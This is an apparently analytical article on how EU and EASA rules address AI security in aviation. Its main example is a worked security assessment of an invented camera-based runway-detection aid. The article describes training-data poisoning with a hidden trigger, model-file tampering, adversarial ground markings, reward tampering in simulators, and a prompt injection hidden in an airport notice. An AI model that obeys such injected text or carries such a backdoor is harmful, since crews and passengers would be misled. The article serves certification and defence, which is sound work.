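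Article 15 requires measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but sets no threshold for deciding whether they are sufficient. EASA's robustness objective LM-13 leaves much the same question open.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates this rule. The rule does not help makers of aircraft equipment, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products certified under EU aviation law.

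### The route through the Basic Regulation

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own rules. Civil aviation is in Section B, so aviation law has to incorporate the requirements.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation 2018/1139, the Basic Regulation, which is the foundation of EU aviation safety law. Under the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, the European Commission must take into account the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, including Article 15, when it adopts detailed airworthiness rules on AI systems that are safety components. This duty began on 27 July 2026.

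The duty to take Article 15 into account falls on the Commission. The requirement can bind the runway finder's maker only through an aviation rule that puts it into effect, so selling a network that is easy to fool would not in itself breach Article 15. The phrase "taken into account" also leaves the Commission some discretion over how much of Article 15 to carry over into aviation rules.

The 2026 amendments kept this route and added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a page on an unofficial site about the Act, reproduces the new text. The amending regulation describes the change as a technical correction, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the European Parliament's research service, describes the aviation amendments as minor. They change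 little for the runway finder because Article 108 already covered airworthiness.

All of the AI Act was due to apply by 2 August 2027, but amendments have delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in products until 2 August 2028. The European Union cites delays in technical standards and national arrangements as reasons for the amendments. The Commission's aviation duty has already started, so EASA and the Commission have to work from requirements that do not yet bind makers of other products.

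The same regulation sets firmer requirements for machinery than for aviation. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B because applying two sets of rules together might have created overlaps. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery law through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The aviation amendments contain no deadline and refer only to Section 2. A recital in the amending regulation states that the Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which is stronger than taking them into account. However, a recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

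A narrower definition of "safety component" could affect the runway finder more than the dates do. The European Union explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems intended solely for "user assistance", automation or convenience do not qualify. EASA describes its Level 1 systems as assistance to humans, so the maker of a runway finder that only draws a line on a display might argue that its product is not a safety component.

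That argument should fail for most landing aids. The same recital describes the target as systems that "could have an adverse impact on the health and safety of persons", and a landing aid that draws the runway 30 metres too far to the left could have that effect. If the argument succeeded, the Commission would have no duty under the AI Act to consider Article 15 for such products, but EASA could still regulate them. The security rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, applies whether or not a component uses AI.

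The amendments also let EU countries allow real-world testing of high-risk AI covered by Section B laws, to check it against Articles 8 to 15. A country that does so must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. The tests must follow the sector's rules, so a flight with an experimental runway finder would still need any permission that aviation law requires.

### NPA 2025-07

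EASA opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to carry out this work. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, divides it into four parts:

- a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act;
- general means of compliance and guidance to go with it;
- changes to the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies;
- changes for other domains, such as aerodromes.

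EASA based the task on Issue 02, so the drafters started from a text that contained IS-01 to IS-03. NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, covers the general part. Its full title, which the Czech aviation authority gives in *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), describes it as "detailed specifications" with associated means of compliance and guidance. Detailed specifications are the same kind of text as certification specifications such as CS-25. EASA adopts them itself, and they normally bind an applicant only when a regulation or a project's certification basis refers to them.

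Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal as a set of technology-independent requirements rather than an adaptation of existing regulations. That is accurate for the first step, but the adaptation is meant to follow. Until then, the specifications are not generally binding on aircraft projects.

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal provides technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, and its stated subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Information security is not among them, although it had its own chapter and three objectives in Issue 02. EASA must still have given it some consideration, because the proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15.

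The four themes of EASA's (2026) paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific are AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. The paper covers security within and alongside these themes, not as a theme of its own. It lists cybersecurity among the evidence that authorities should expect, includes a question under AI assurance about how the applicant protected its data sets, and names cyber threats among the things to detect after a system enters service.

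EASA has moved other objectives too. For example, in November 2025 slides promoting the proposal, it moved overreliance on AI from ethics to human factors. Distributing security in the same way would help because the team that collects the runway images is also the one that can protect them. But to meet IS-03, the applicant has to show that its security controls work. If it were asked only whether its data sets are "protected", it could answer by describing its passwords and access lists. If the final rules spread security across several subjects, they should keep an explicit requirement to test the controls, either in the AI specifications or in AMC 20-42.

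The terms of reference also list the regulations that EASA intends to amend. One of the 17 entries is Part-IS, but it names only the regulation for airlines, maintenance and air traffic services. It omits the one for the design and production organisations most likely to train a network for an aircraft. The omission may be shorthand, and EASA could instead add duties for designers to the initial airworthiness regulation, which is on the list. Taken literally, though, the list means that EASA would update the security rules for the airline that loads the runway finder's model file but not those for the company that trained the model.

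Companies may also use AI to build the system, for example to mark the corners of runways in training images. EASA proposes that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. Checking a random sample would not count as full verification. Without full verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The rule is also sound for security, because an attacker who altered a labelling tool could move thousands of labels at once.

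EASA initially gave the public three months to comment, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting the agency's responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual domains, and Ryan still described it as forthcoming. An applicant in 2026 therefore cannot certify a runway finder against the new specifications, but can use them to anticipate what EASA may put into a special condition.

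### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

On 3 June 2026, while the first rules were under review, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper behind them and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. EASA's consultation page lists only the proposed version.

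mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that large language models are in scope as well. According to the post, every applicant must still carry out the whole trustworthiness analysis, including the security assessment, whatever the application. That keeps the principle of Issue 02, but the new subjects give attackers opportunities that Issue 02's short list of attacks did not anticipate.

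At **Level 3**, the AI has full authority to decide and act. A remote supervisor steps in at Level 3A when the system raises an alert, while no person takes part at Level 3B. Suppose the runway finder steers an aircraft at Level 3A. The case for giving it DAL C depended on the crew comparing its position with another display. A remote supervisor looks only after an alert, so if an attacker shifts the detected runway by 30 metres without triggering one, no person checks the position. An attack that misleads only the network could then have catastrophic effects. Under DO-356A, the protection rises from one security measure at SAL 2 to two independent measures, one at SAL 3 and the other at SAL 2.

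An attacker could also target the alert by suppressing it, cutting the supervisor's link, or setting off false alerts on many aircraft at once so that nobody can deal with the real one. According to the blog post, EASA also proposes an independent "operational oversight system" to replace a watchful person, but such a system helps only if it does not rely on the same camera.

**Reinforcement learning.** In this approach nobody labels examples. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step t. Training looks for the behaviour that makes the expected value of

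Σ γᵗ · rₜ

as large as possible, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward and the simulator take the place of labelled data, so an attacker would go after them.

For example, a program might learn to land in a crosswind using a reward of −y², where y is the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the runway's centreline. This reward is highest on the centreline. An attacker changes the simulator so that it calculates the reward as −(y + 20)² when the wind comes from one rare direction. The reward is then highest at y = −20, so the program learns to land 20 metres to the left of the centreline in that wind. An aircraft with main wheels 7.6 metres apart would put its left wheels 23.8 metres from the centreline, 1.3 metres past the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

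Tests scored by the same simulator would give this landing full marks. EASA's advice in Issue 02 to pay special attention to labels would not help, because there are no labels. But a reward is often a few lines of ordinary code that a reviewer can read and the developer can hash and sign. The simulator is much larger and harder to review. The most useful check would be to test the finished program in a different simulator from a different supplier.

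Symbolic AI systems draw conclusions from a stored collection of facts and rules. Reviewers can read the facts, unlike a network's weights, so they have a fair chance of finding a malicious one. But one false fact can affect many conclusions. If someone changes a runway's length from 1,800 to 2,800 metres, the system may recommend landing a heavy aircraft there and give a logical explanation, which would make the attack more convincing. The defence is to sign the collection and compare it with official aeronautical data.

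Designers can combine the two approaches by using a neural network to identify what is in the camera image and a symbolic system to decide how to respond. An attacker then needs to fool only the network, because the symbolic system may reason correctly from a false detection, such as a runway that is not there.

**Language models.** A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in text the model should treat only as information. Ryan describes a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, that helps crews organise information and compare options. If a similar assistant used a language model to summarise airport notices, an attacker might add a sentence to a notice telling the model to leave out a runway closure. A pilot reading the original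 notice would find the sentence odd, but the model might follow it, and the pilot would see only the summary.

None of the usual descriptions of evasion fits this well, because the change is not small, the computer may accept the input as genuine, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights. An operational design domain is also much harder to define for free text than for runway images, since almost any sentence could appear in a notice. The designer can reduce the danger by showing the original text beside the summary and by preventing the model from changing the route or any aircraft setting.

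Most applicants would also have to buy their language model. The blog post reports that EASA is cautiously open to ready-made models, subject to strict criticality limits and careful evaluation of performance. A buyer cannot inspect the model's training data and may be unable to retrain it, so the buyer should test it against attacks as well as measure its average performance.

According to the post, Issue 03 could lower the required assurance level by one for an AI system that makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum level, and a special board would judge each case. The idea is reasonable for accidents, since a runway finder that prevents ten bad landings for every one it causes is worth having. But this kind of calculation is based on the conditions that aircraft ordinarily meet, and an attacker would create others.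 EASA should therefore state that a reduced DAL leaves the SAL unchanged.

### Standards outside EASA

EASA's specifications will need industry standards to supply the detail, as CS 25.1319 needed DO-326A. The closest candidate for learned components is ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019, and it was still a draft in 2025. It belongs with ARP4754A and DO-178C, which address mistakes; deliberate attacks are covered by the security standards. If ARP6983 keeps to that scope, its data records and robustness tests will be useful evidence for a security assessment, but the threats will have to be identified from another source.

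The draft European standard prEN 18282, by contrast, deals only with attacks. Its contents list, given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely, with a section for each of the five kinds of attack that the Act names. Each of these sections covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Another section covers generative AI, including language models. The table lists the draft's testing topics beside the nearest aviation guidance.

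| Testing topic in prEN 18282 | Nearest aviation guidance |
|---|---|
| Events in the life cycle that call for testing | Continuous assessment under ORG-02, with no interval for new tests |
| Resistance to poisoning | The STRIP example under IS-03 |
| Adversarial tests, including assumptions about the attacker's knowledge | Adversarial test cases under LM-13, with no stated attacker |
| Tests for confidentiality attacks | Oracle attacks named under IS-01, with no test suggested |
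| Combined attacks and red teams, who act as attackers | Penetration testing under DO-356A |
| Acceptance criteria | Acceptable risk under AMC 20-42, with no required level of resistance |

The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge would be a real improvement on LM-13, because a supplier reporting that its network resists attack would have to state whether the attacker had the weights, a second-hand unit or nothing. The acceptance criteria look less promising because they share one page with five other headings, which leaves no room for limits suited to different kinds of system. The draft probably tells developers to set their own criteria, as EASA does.

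iTeh lists the standard as unpublished, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. Even then, the runway finder's maker could not use it to claim compliance with aviation law. Harmonised standards under the AI Act help companies whose products come directly under the Act, and aircraft do not. The maker could still offer its test results to EASA as part of a security case, and EASA could refer to the standard in its means of compliance.

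In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting, and favours gradual introduction and industry consensus standards. The roadmap creates no certification requirement, so a manufacturer that brought the runway finder to the FAA would be subject to the agency's security special conditions, which cover unauthorised access in general terms and do not specifically mention training data.

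### Separate requirements or a longer DO-326A

Regulators and industry largely agree that learned components need more security guidance. This could be provided by writing separate requirements for AI, as the AI Act and prEN 18282 do, or by extending DO-326A and its companion documents, which is closer to EASA's approach in Issue 02. The positions manufacturers took in the consultation on NPA 2025-07 were not yet on record in September 2026, because EASA will normally publish the comments together with its replies.

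The Aerospace Industries Association made the best-known industry case for new requirements in 2024, when it warned that existing guidance does not protect training data. Its point is hard to dispute. Separate requirements could cover the training computers and painted markings that the existing standards may leave out, without waiting for the DO-356A committee to revise documents that also apply to every conventional system.

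Testing neural networks also requires different skills from testing gateways and loading ports. A general instruction to perform refutation testing does not include specific advice, such as trying random search when a gradient attack gets stuck. Avionics engineers would find such advice more easily in a standard written for AI.

However, an attack can cross the boundary between AI and the rest of the aircraft. A contractor who loads an altered model file exploits both a weak loader and an opaque neural network. Two teams working to separate standards could each assume that the other had dealt with the problem. A single assessment requires someone to trace the whole attack and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. EU legislators were worried about overlapping rules when they moved machinery to Section B, and EASA advises authorities to consider its AI themes together "rather than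 as separate checklists".

Duplication would also cost money. If the maker of the runway finder had to assess the same signature check under both DO-326A and an AI standard, the second assessment would probably add paperwork but little protection. The expense would be hardest on small companies, and many developers of learned components are small.

A European requirement might also make European and US rules diverge again. According to one committee member, the FAA can directly use only consensus standards, so it could adopt a revised DO-356A more easily than a specification that EASA wrote alone.

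Much of the disagreement disappears when the assessment and the test methods are considered separately. The DO-326A assessment method works for learned components, and the research on poisoning and evasion gives no reason to change it. Engineers lack technical content, such as which attacks to run, what to assume about the attacker, and how a network's test results should change the level of threat.

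DO-178C offers a precedent for adding such content. Its committee wrote supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which add or change objectives only for teams that use those techniques. An AI supplement to DO-356A could do the same and take its tests from prEN 18282. It would also have to bring training data inside the security scope and define IUEI to include misleading inputs, however they reach the sensor. Otherwise it would leave out the attacks that prompted it.

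The drawback of an AI supplement is that it would probably take years. The committee has deferred even security logging to its full revision of DO-356A. EASA could put short requirements on poisoning, model tampering and evasion into its own specifications now, make them part of the existing PISRA, and accept the supplement as a means of compliance when it appears.

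## A worked assessment of a camera-based landing aid

Until EASA or the DO-356A committee adds such requirements, the runway finder's maker has to build its security case from DO-178C, DO-326A and IS-01 to IS-03. The runway finder's design follows the visual landing system in EASA's Issue 02, which describes a prototype by Daedalean. The product is invented, so every distance, quantity and score given for it is illustrative.

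EASA's example offers little help with security. Its information security part applies only ORG-02, the provision on organisations, and leaves out IS-01 to IS-03.

### The system and its perimeter

Daedalean designed its prototype for private aircraft flying in daylight and good weather. The pilot selects a runway that the system has recognised, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, much as a radio landing system would. The network finds the runway in colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. Conventional software uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position and smooths that position from one image to the next.

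The runway finder does the same on an airliner with two pilots. It gives information without suggesting any action, which EASA classes as Level 1A. The maker limits the ODD to 20 airports with paved runways at least 45 metres wide, in daylight, without snow and with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. Guidance starts 5 kilometres from the runway's aiming point and stops when the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground. The crew then land by eye, with about 1.1 kilometres, or 16 seconds, left on a normal 3-degree approach.

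The system receives camera images, satellite positions, terrain heights, the phase of flight and electrical power, and it sends guidance to a cockpit display. Maintenance staff install new software through a loading port. The maker draws a security perimeter around all these connections in the aircraft.

Because IS-01 also covers data sets, the maker defines another perimeter around the systems on the ground. It contains the image store, the training computers, the computer that converts the network and the device that signs the finished file. The company that sells images to the maker and the cloud service that trains the network are outside it. The maker has to write down its assumptions about both, for example that nobody at the seller can change a label without leaving a record, and find evidence for each one.

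### Why the maker rates misleading guidance as major

The threat condition is that an attacker makes the display show a plausible but wrong position during an approach, without any warning.

EASA says its example can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous. That would put the network at DAL B, which the agency does not yet accept for learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues rated a simpler aid, a display of airport signs, lower, at DAL D, because the pilots still watch their surroundings and keep full control.

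The maker argues for a rating of major, which lies between these and gives DAL C. The crew can see the runway throughout the approach, and after the guidance disappears they have time to correct their path or go around. A minor rating would be too low because the crew follow the guidance for almost a minute and may trust it more than their own judgement. Arriving at 60 metres well off the correct path reduces the safety margin and adds work at a busy moment.

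Daedalean's prototype display gives the crew some help by showing an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners that the network has found. If those corners are 30 metres to the left of the runway, a crew that looks at the display can see the mismatch. EASA advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The maker should therefore give crews false guidance in a simulator, without warning them, and count how many notice in time.

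If too many crews miss it, the rating becomes "hazardous" and EASA's DAL limit then applies to the project. The maker has a strong commercial reason to conclude that crews are attentive, so EASA should agree the pass mark before the trial.

An attack that also altered the aircraft's navigation data would be a separate threat condition, probably with a more severe effect, and the maker would have to assess it too.

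### Scoring the attacks

The maker scores the difficulty of each attack out of 30, with up to ten points each for preparation, opportunity and execution. The level of threat is high below 12 points, moderate from 12 to 17, low from 18 to 23 and very low at 24 or above. The maker accepts a low level of threat for a major effect, but requires a very low level for a hazardous or catastrophic effect.

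These bands are illustrative, and EASA's AMC 20-42 has no such scale. The maker would have to agree on a scale with EASA, preferably before scoring anything.

### An altered model file

In this scenario, a maintenance contractor connects a laptop to the loading port and installs a network with altered weights. The first version of the loader checks only the part number and a CRC. The contractor needs to know the file format (5 points), can reach a parked aircraft on most nights (2) and needs moderate skill to make the CRC match the altered file (4). The total is 11, so the threat level is high.

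The maker adds a signature check at SAL 2, rejects old versions and keeps the signing key on a device that it never connects to the training computers. The contractor can still reach the aircraft but now also needs the key, which is locked up at the maker's premises. The score rises to 25, which corresponds to a very low level of threat.

Testers can check these measures thoroughly because every test has a known correct answer. If they change one weight in a signed file, load an old version, or swap the file between checking and use, the aircraft should refuse to run the network. Someone with access to the key could still misuse it, but the maker can handle that as other software suppliers do, by requiring two people to approve each signature and keeping a record. If airlines hold any keys, AMC 20-42 calls for instructions on managing them.

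### Poisoned training images

The maker buys 40,000 of its 100,000 training images, already labelled, from an outside company. An attacker breaks into that company's computers, adds a small white cross to some images and moves the runway corners in their labels. Later, the attacker puts a similar cross beside a real runway. Finding the supplier takes some research (4), the attacker has years to act (2), and altering the images takes moderate skill (4). The total of 10 gives a high threat level.

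In EASA's example, the developer stores its images on its own computers with cryptographic checksums. It may train the network on a cloud service, relying on data integrity and on verification of the trained network rather than of the training process. This protects reasonably well against accidental faults, because a network that performs well is usable regardless of how the cloud service produced it. But the strategy would not catch a backdoor, because a network with a backdoor also performs well in tests.

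Other precautions in the example are more useful. Several people label the images independently. A separate group prepares the test set, and nobody labels it until testing begins. Engineers also use *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network, to check whether the network relies on unusual markings or nearby objects. A map might highlight the white cross, but only if somebody examines an image that contains the cross.

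The maker relabels all the purchased images itself and splits its purchases between two sellers. To measure how often its reviewers miss altered labels, it secretly moves the labels in 200 images and removes those images before training. If the reviewers find all 200, the maker can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1.5% of such changes. The test does not measure how well they detect attacks that leave the labels correct.

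The maker also adds a conventional program that works independently of the network. It compares the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and a stored map of the runway, and removes the guidance if they differ by more than 10 metres sideways. If an aircraft with main wheels 7.6 metres apart were 10 metres off the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway, the wheels nearest the edge would still be 8.7 metres inside it.

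Height is harder to check because satellite positions are usually less accurate vertically. Suppose the program tolerates a difference of 20 metres. An aircraft that flew 20 metres too low on a 3-degree path would reach the ground

20 / tan 3° ≈ 380 metres

before its aiming point. If the aiming point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, the aircraft would land 80 metres short of it. The maker therefore adds the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and compares it with the stored terrain heights. If this reduces the tolerance to 5 metres, the aircraft would touch down about 95 metres before its aiming point, safely on the runway.

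Engineers can test this monitor by replacing the network with a program that outputs wrong positions of every size and direction. The results hold regardless of what caused the network's error, even if it was a trigger nobody has thought of. With this monitor, however, the runway finder gives no guidance when satellite navigation is unavailable, so it cannot serve as a backup.

With these measures the score is 19, a low level of threat, which the maker's scale accepts for a major effect. But the score only reflects how hard it would be to plant and exploit a backdoor. It does not measure the likelihood that this network already has one, and no number of clean test images can put a limit on that likelihood. The maker assigns SAL 2 to the monitor rather than to its ground controls, which may not qualify for a SAL.

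### A misleading marking near the runway

The attacker buys a second-hand unit, uses it to design a pattern that shifts the network's estimate, and lays the pattern in a field near the runway. The design work is demanding (6), the field is easy to reach (3), and the pattern takes moderate skill to produce (4). The scores total 13, which is a moderate level of threat and too high to be acceptable for an effect classed as major.

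The maker replaces the exact confidence value with a coarse warning, so an attacker learns less from a copied unit. It also relies on the same monitor, which forces the attacker to either keep the error small or deceive satellite navigation too. The score rises to 17, one point short. The maker then prints its own patterns, flies over them and retrains the network, but it cannot justify another point because there is no agreed way to convert the results into a level of threat. It therefore limits the ODD to airports that agree to inspect the surrounding ground every day, which shortens the time a pattern can stay in place and brings the score to 19.

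The maker has to do this work only if it treats the marking as IUEI. The definition that the FAA (2024) quotes in its proposed rule includes "the effects of external systems", which might cover a projector but probably not a painted sheet in a field. If the maker excludes the sheet, it needs no security rating or agreement with the airports, although the aircraft faces the same danger. The maker would still have to consider the pattern under LM-13.

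The system should also save the camera images whenever the monitor removes the guidance. EASA's example allows a system with limited storage to record only its outputs, which would leave investigators without a picture of the pattern.

The table shows the three decisions. Each score is the sum of preparation, opportunity and execution.

| Scenario | Illustrative score before | Main measures | Illustrative score after | Decision for a major effect |
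|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model file | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 (high) | Signature and version check at SAL 2; separate signing device | 9 + 7 + 9 = 25 (very low) | Acceptable |
| Poisoned images | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 (high) | Monitor at SAL 2; new labels; two sellers | 6 + 6 + 7 = 19 (low) | Acceptable as a judgement, though tests cannot rule out a backdoor |
| Misleading marking | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 (moderate) | Monitor at SAL 2; coarse warning; airport inspections | 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 (low) | Acceptable, if the maker assesses it as a security risk at all |

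Another competent team could easily score the poisoning or the marking two points lower and reject the design, but a two-point difference would not change the decision on the altered file.

### The evidence the maker owes

The table combines the evidence from the different processes. For the conventional software, DO-178C calls for its usual Level C evidence.

| Source of the requirement | Altered model file | Poisoned images | Misleading marking |
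|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Requirements, trace links, code reviews and tests for the loader; record of the approved file | The same for the monitor; version records for every data set | The same for the monitor and display |
| DO-326A, with methods from DO-356A | Threat scenario; signature requirement; attempts to bypass the loader; final risk assessment | Threat scenario; assumptions about the seller and cloud service; attempts to bypass the monitor; final risk assessment | A reasoned decision on whether it is IUEI; if so, a scenario, bypass tests and final risk assessment |
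| IS-01 | Model tampering identified as a risk | Risks identified for each data set and supplier | Evasion through the camera identified as a risk |
| IS-02 | Description of the signature, version check and control of the key | Description of the labelling, purchasing and monitor | Description of the monitor, coarse warning and inspections |
| IS-03 | Results from loading altered, old and swapped files | Results of the planted-label trial, trigger searches and monitor tests | Results of flights over printed patterns and of monitor tests |

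The maker can extend DO-178C's trace links to its images. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the data sets as high-level software requirements and tagged each file to link it to a written data requirement, such as one for images taken in fog. These tags help an engineer find missing conditions and trace a bad batch, but they do not help to recognise a malicious image, because a foggy picture with a white cross still satisfies the requirement for fog.

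EASA has also not settled how much of the training data belongs to the type design, the approved definition of the product. It says existing rules may need new guidance on this and on which AI-related records a company must keep. The maker should keep every training image for as long as the aircraft are in service. If an image seller reports a break-in ten years later, the maker will need the original files to find out whether its network was trained on affected images.

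Much of this evidence would depend on negotiation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators have no guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use for EASA's learning assurance objectives. Two makers could therefore gain approval for the same kind of network with different evidence.

### From advice to automatic control

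Suppose the maker now connects the runway finder to the autopilot so that the autopilot can fly the aircraft to touchdown. EASA expects such a link to bring more severe failure conditions and a higher AI level, probably Level 2 or above. Dmitriev and colleagues would assign their sign reader DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft, if it supported fully autonomous taxiing. When an airliner is a few metres above the ground, the crew might have only a second or two to notice a false position, so the maker has to assume a catastrophic effect.

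| Rating | Advice to the crew | Automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Major | Catastrophic |
| DAL of the network | C | A |
| Security measures | SAL 2 | One at SAL 3 and one at SAL 2, independent of each other |
| Illustrative score needed | 18 | 24 |
| Altered file (25) | Acceptable | Acceptable once the maker adds another barrier |
| Poisoned images (19) | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Misleading marking (19) | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

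The difficulty scores stay the same because the attacks are no easier than before. To protect the model file, the maker raises the signature check to SAL 3 and adds an independent barrier at SAL 2. For example, a separate computer could compare the file with a hash that reached the aircraft by another route.

Countering poisoning would need five more points, which are hard to find. Extra reviewers would catch more of the recognisable changes but still miss the others. A second network, trained on images from a different source, would force the attacker to poison both collections. Dmitriev and colleagues combined two DAL D networks into a DAL C system in this way, but EASA prohibits such reductions in assurance level within an AI/ML constituent, so the maker cannot use that approach here. The maker could instead strengthen the monitor, but a conventional source accurate enough to keep an automatic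 landing safe could guide the aircraft by itself, so the network would add little.

Under Issue 02, the DAL limit would rule out this design whatever its security scores. The one-level reduction that mefby.vercel.app reports from Proposed Issue 03 would not change that, because even DAL B is above the limit. In this case, the limit keeps an unresolved poisoning risk away from the flight controls.

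Years of good landings would be useful evidence about ordinary errors when EASA revisits the limit, but a network with an unused backdoor would have the same record. The agency should therefore ask for a separate argument about poisoning before it accepts learned components at DAL A or B.

Until then, the maker could let a conventional radio landing system steer and use the network only to warn the crew when the two disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues assigned DAL C to a comparable version of their sign reader, which can warn the crew or apply the brakes. A poisoned network could still raise a false alarm or fail to warn the crew, but it could not steer the aircraft off the runway.
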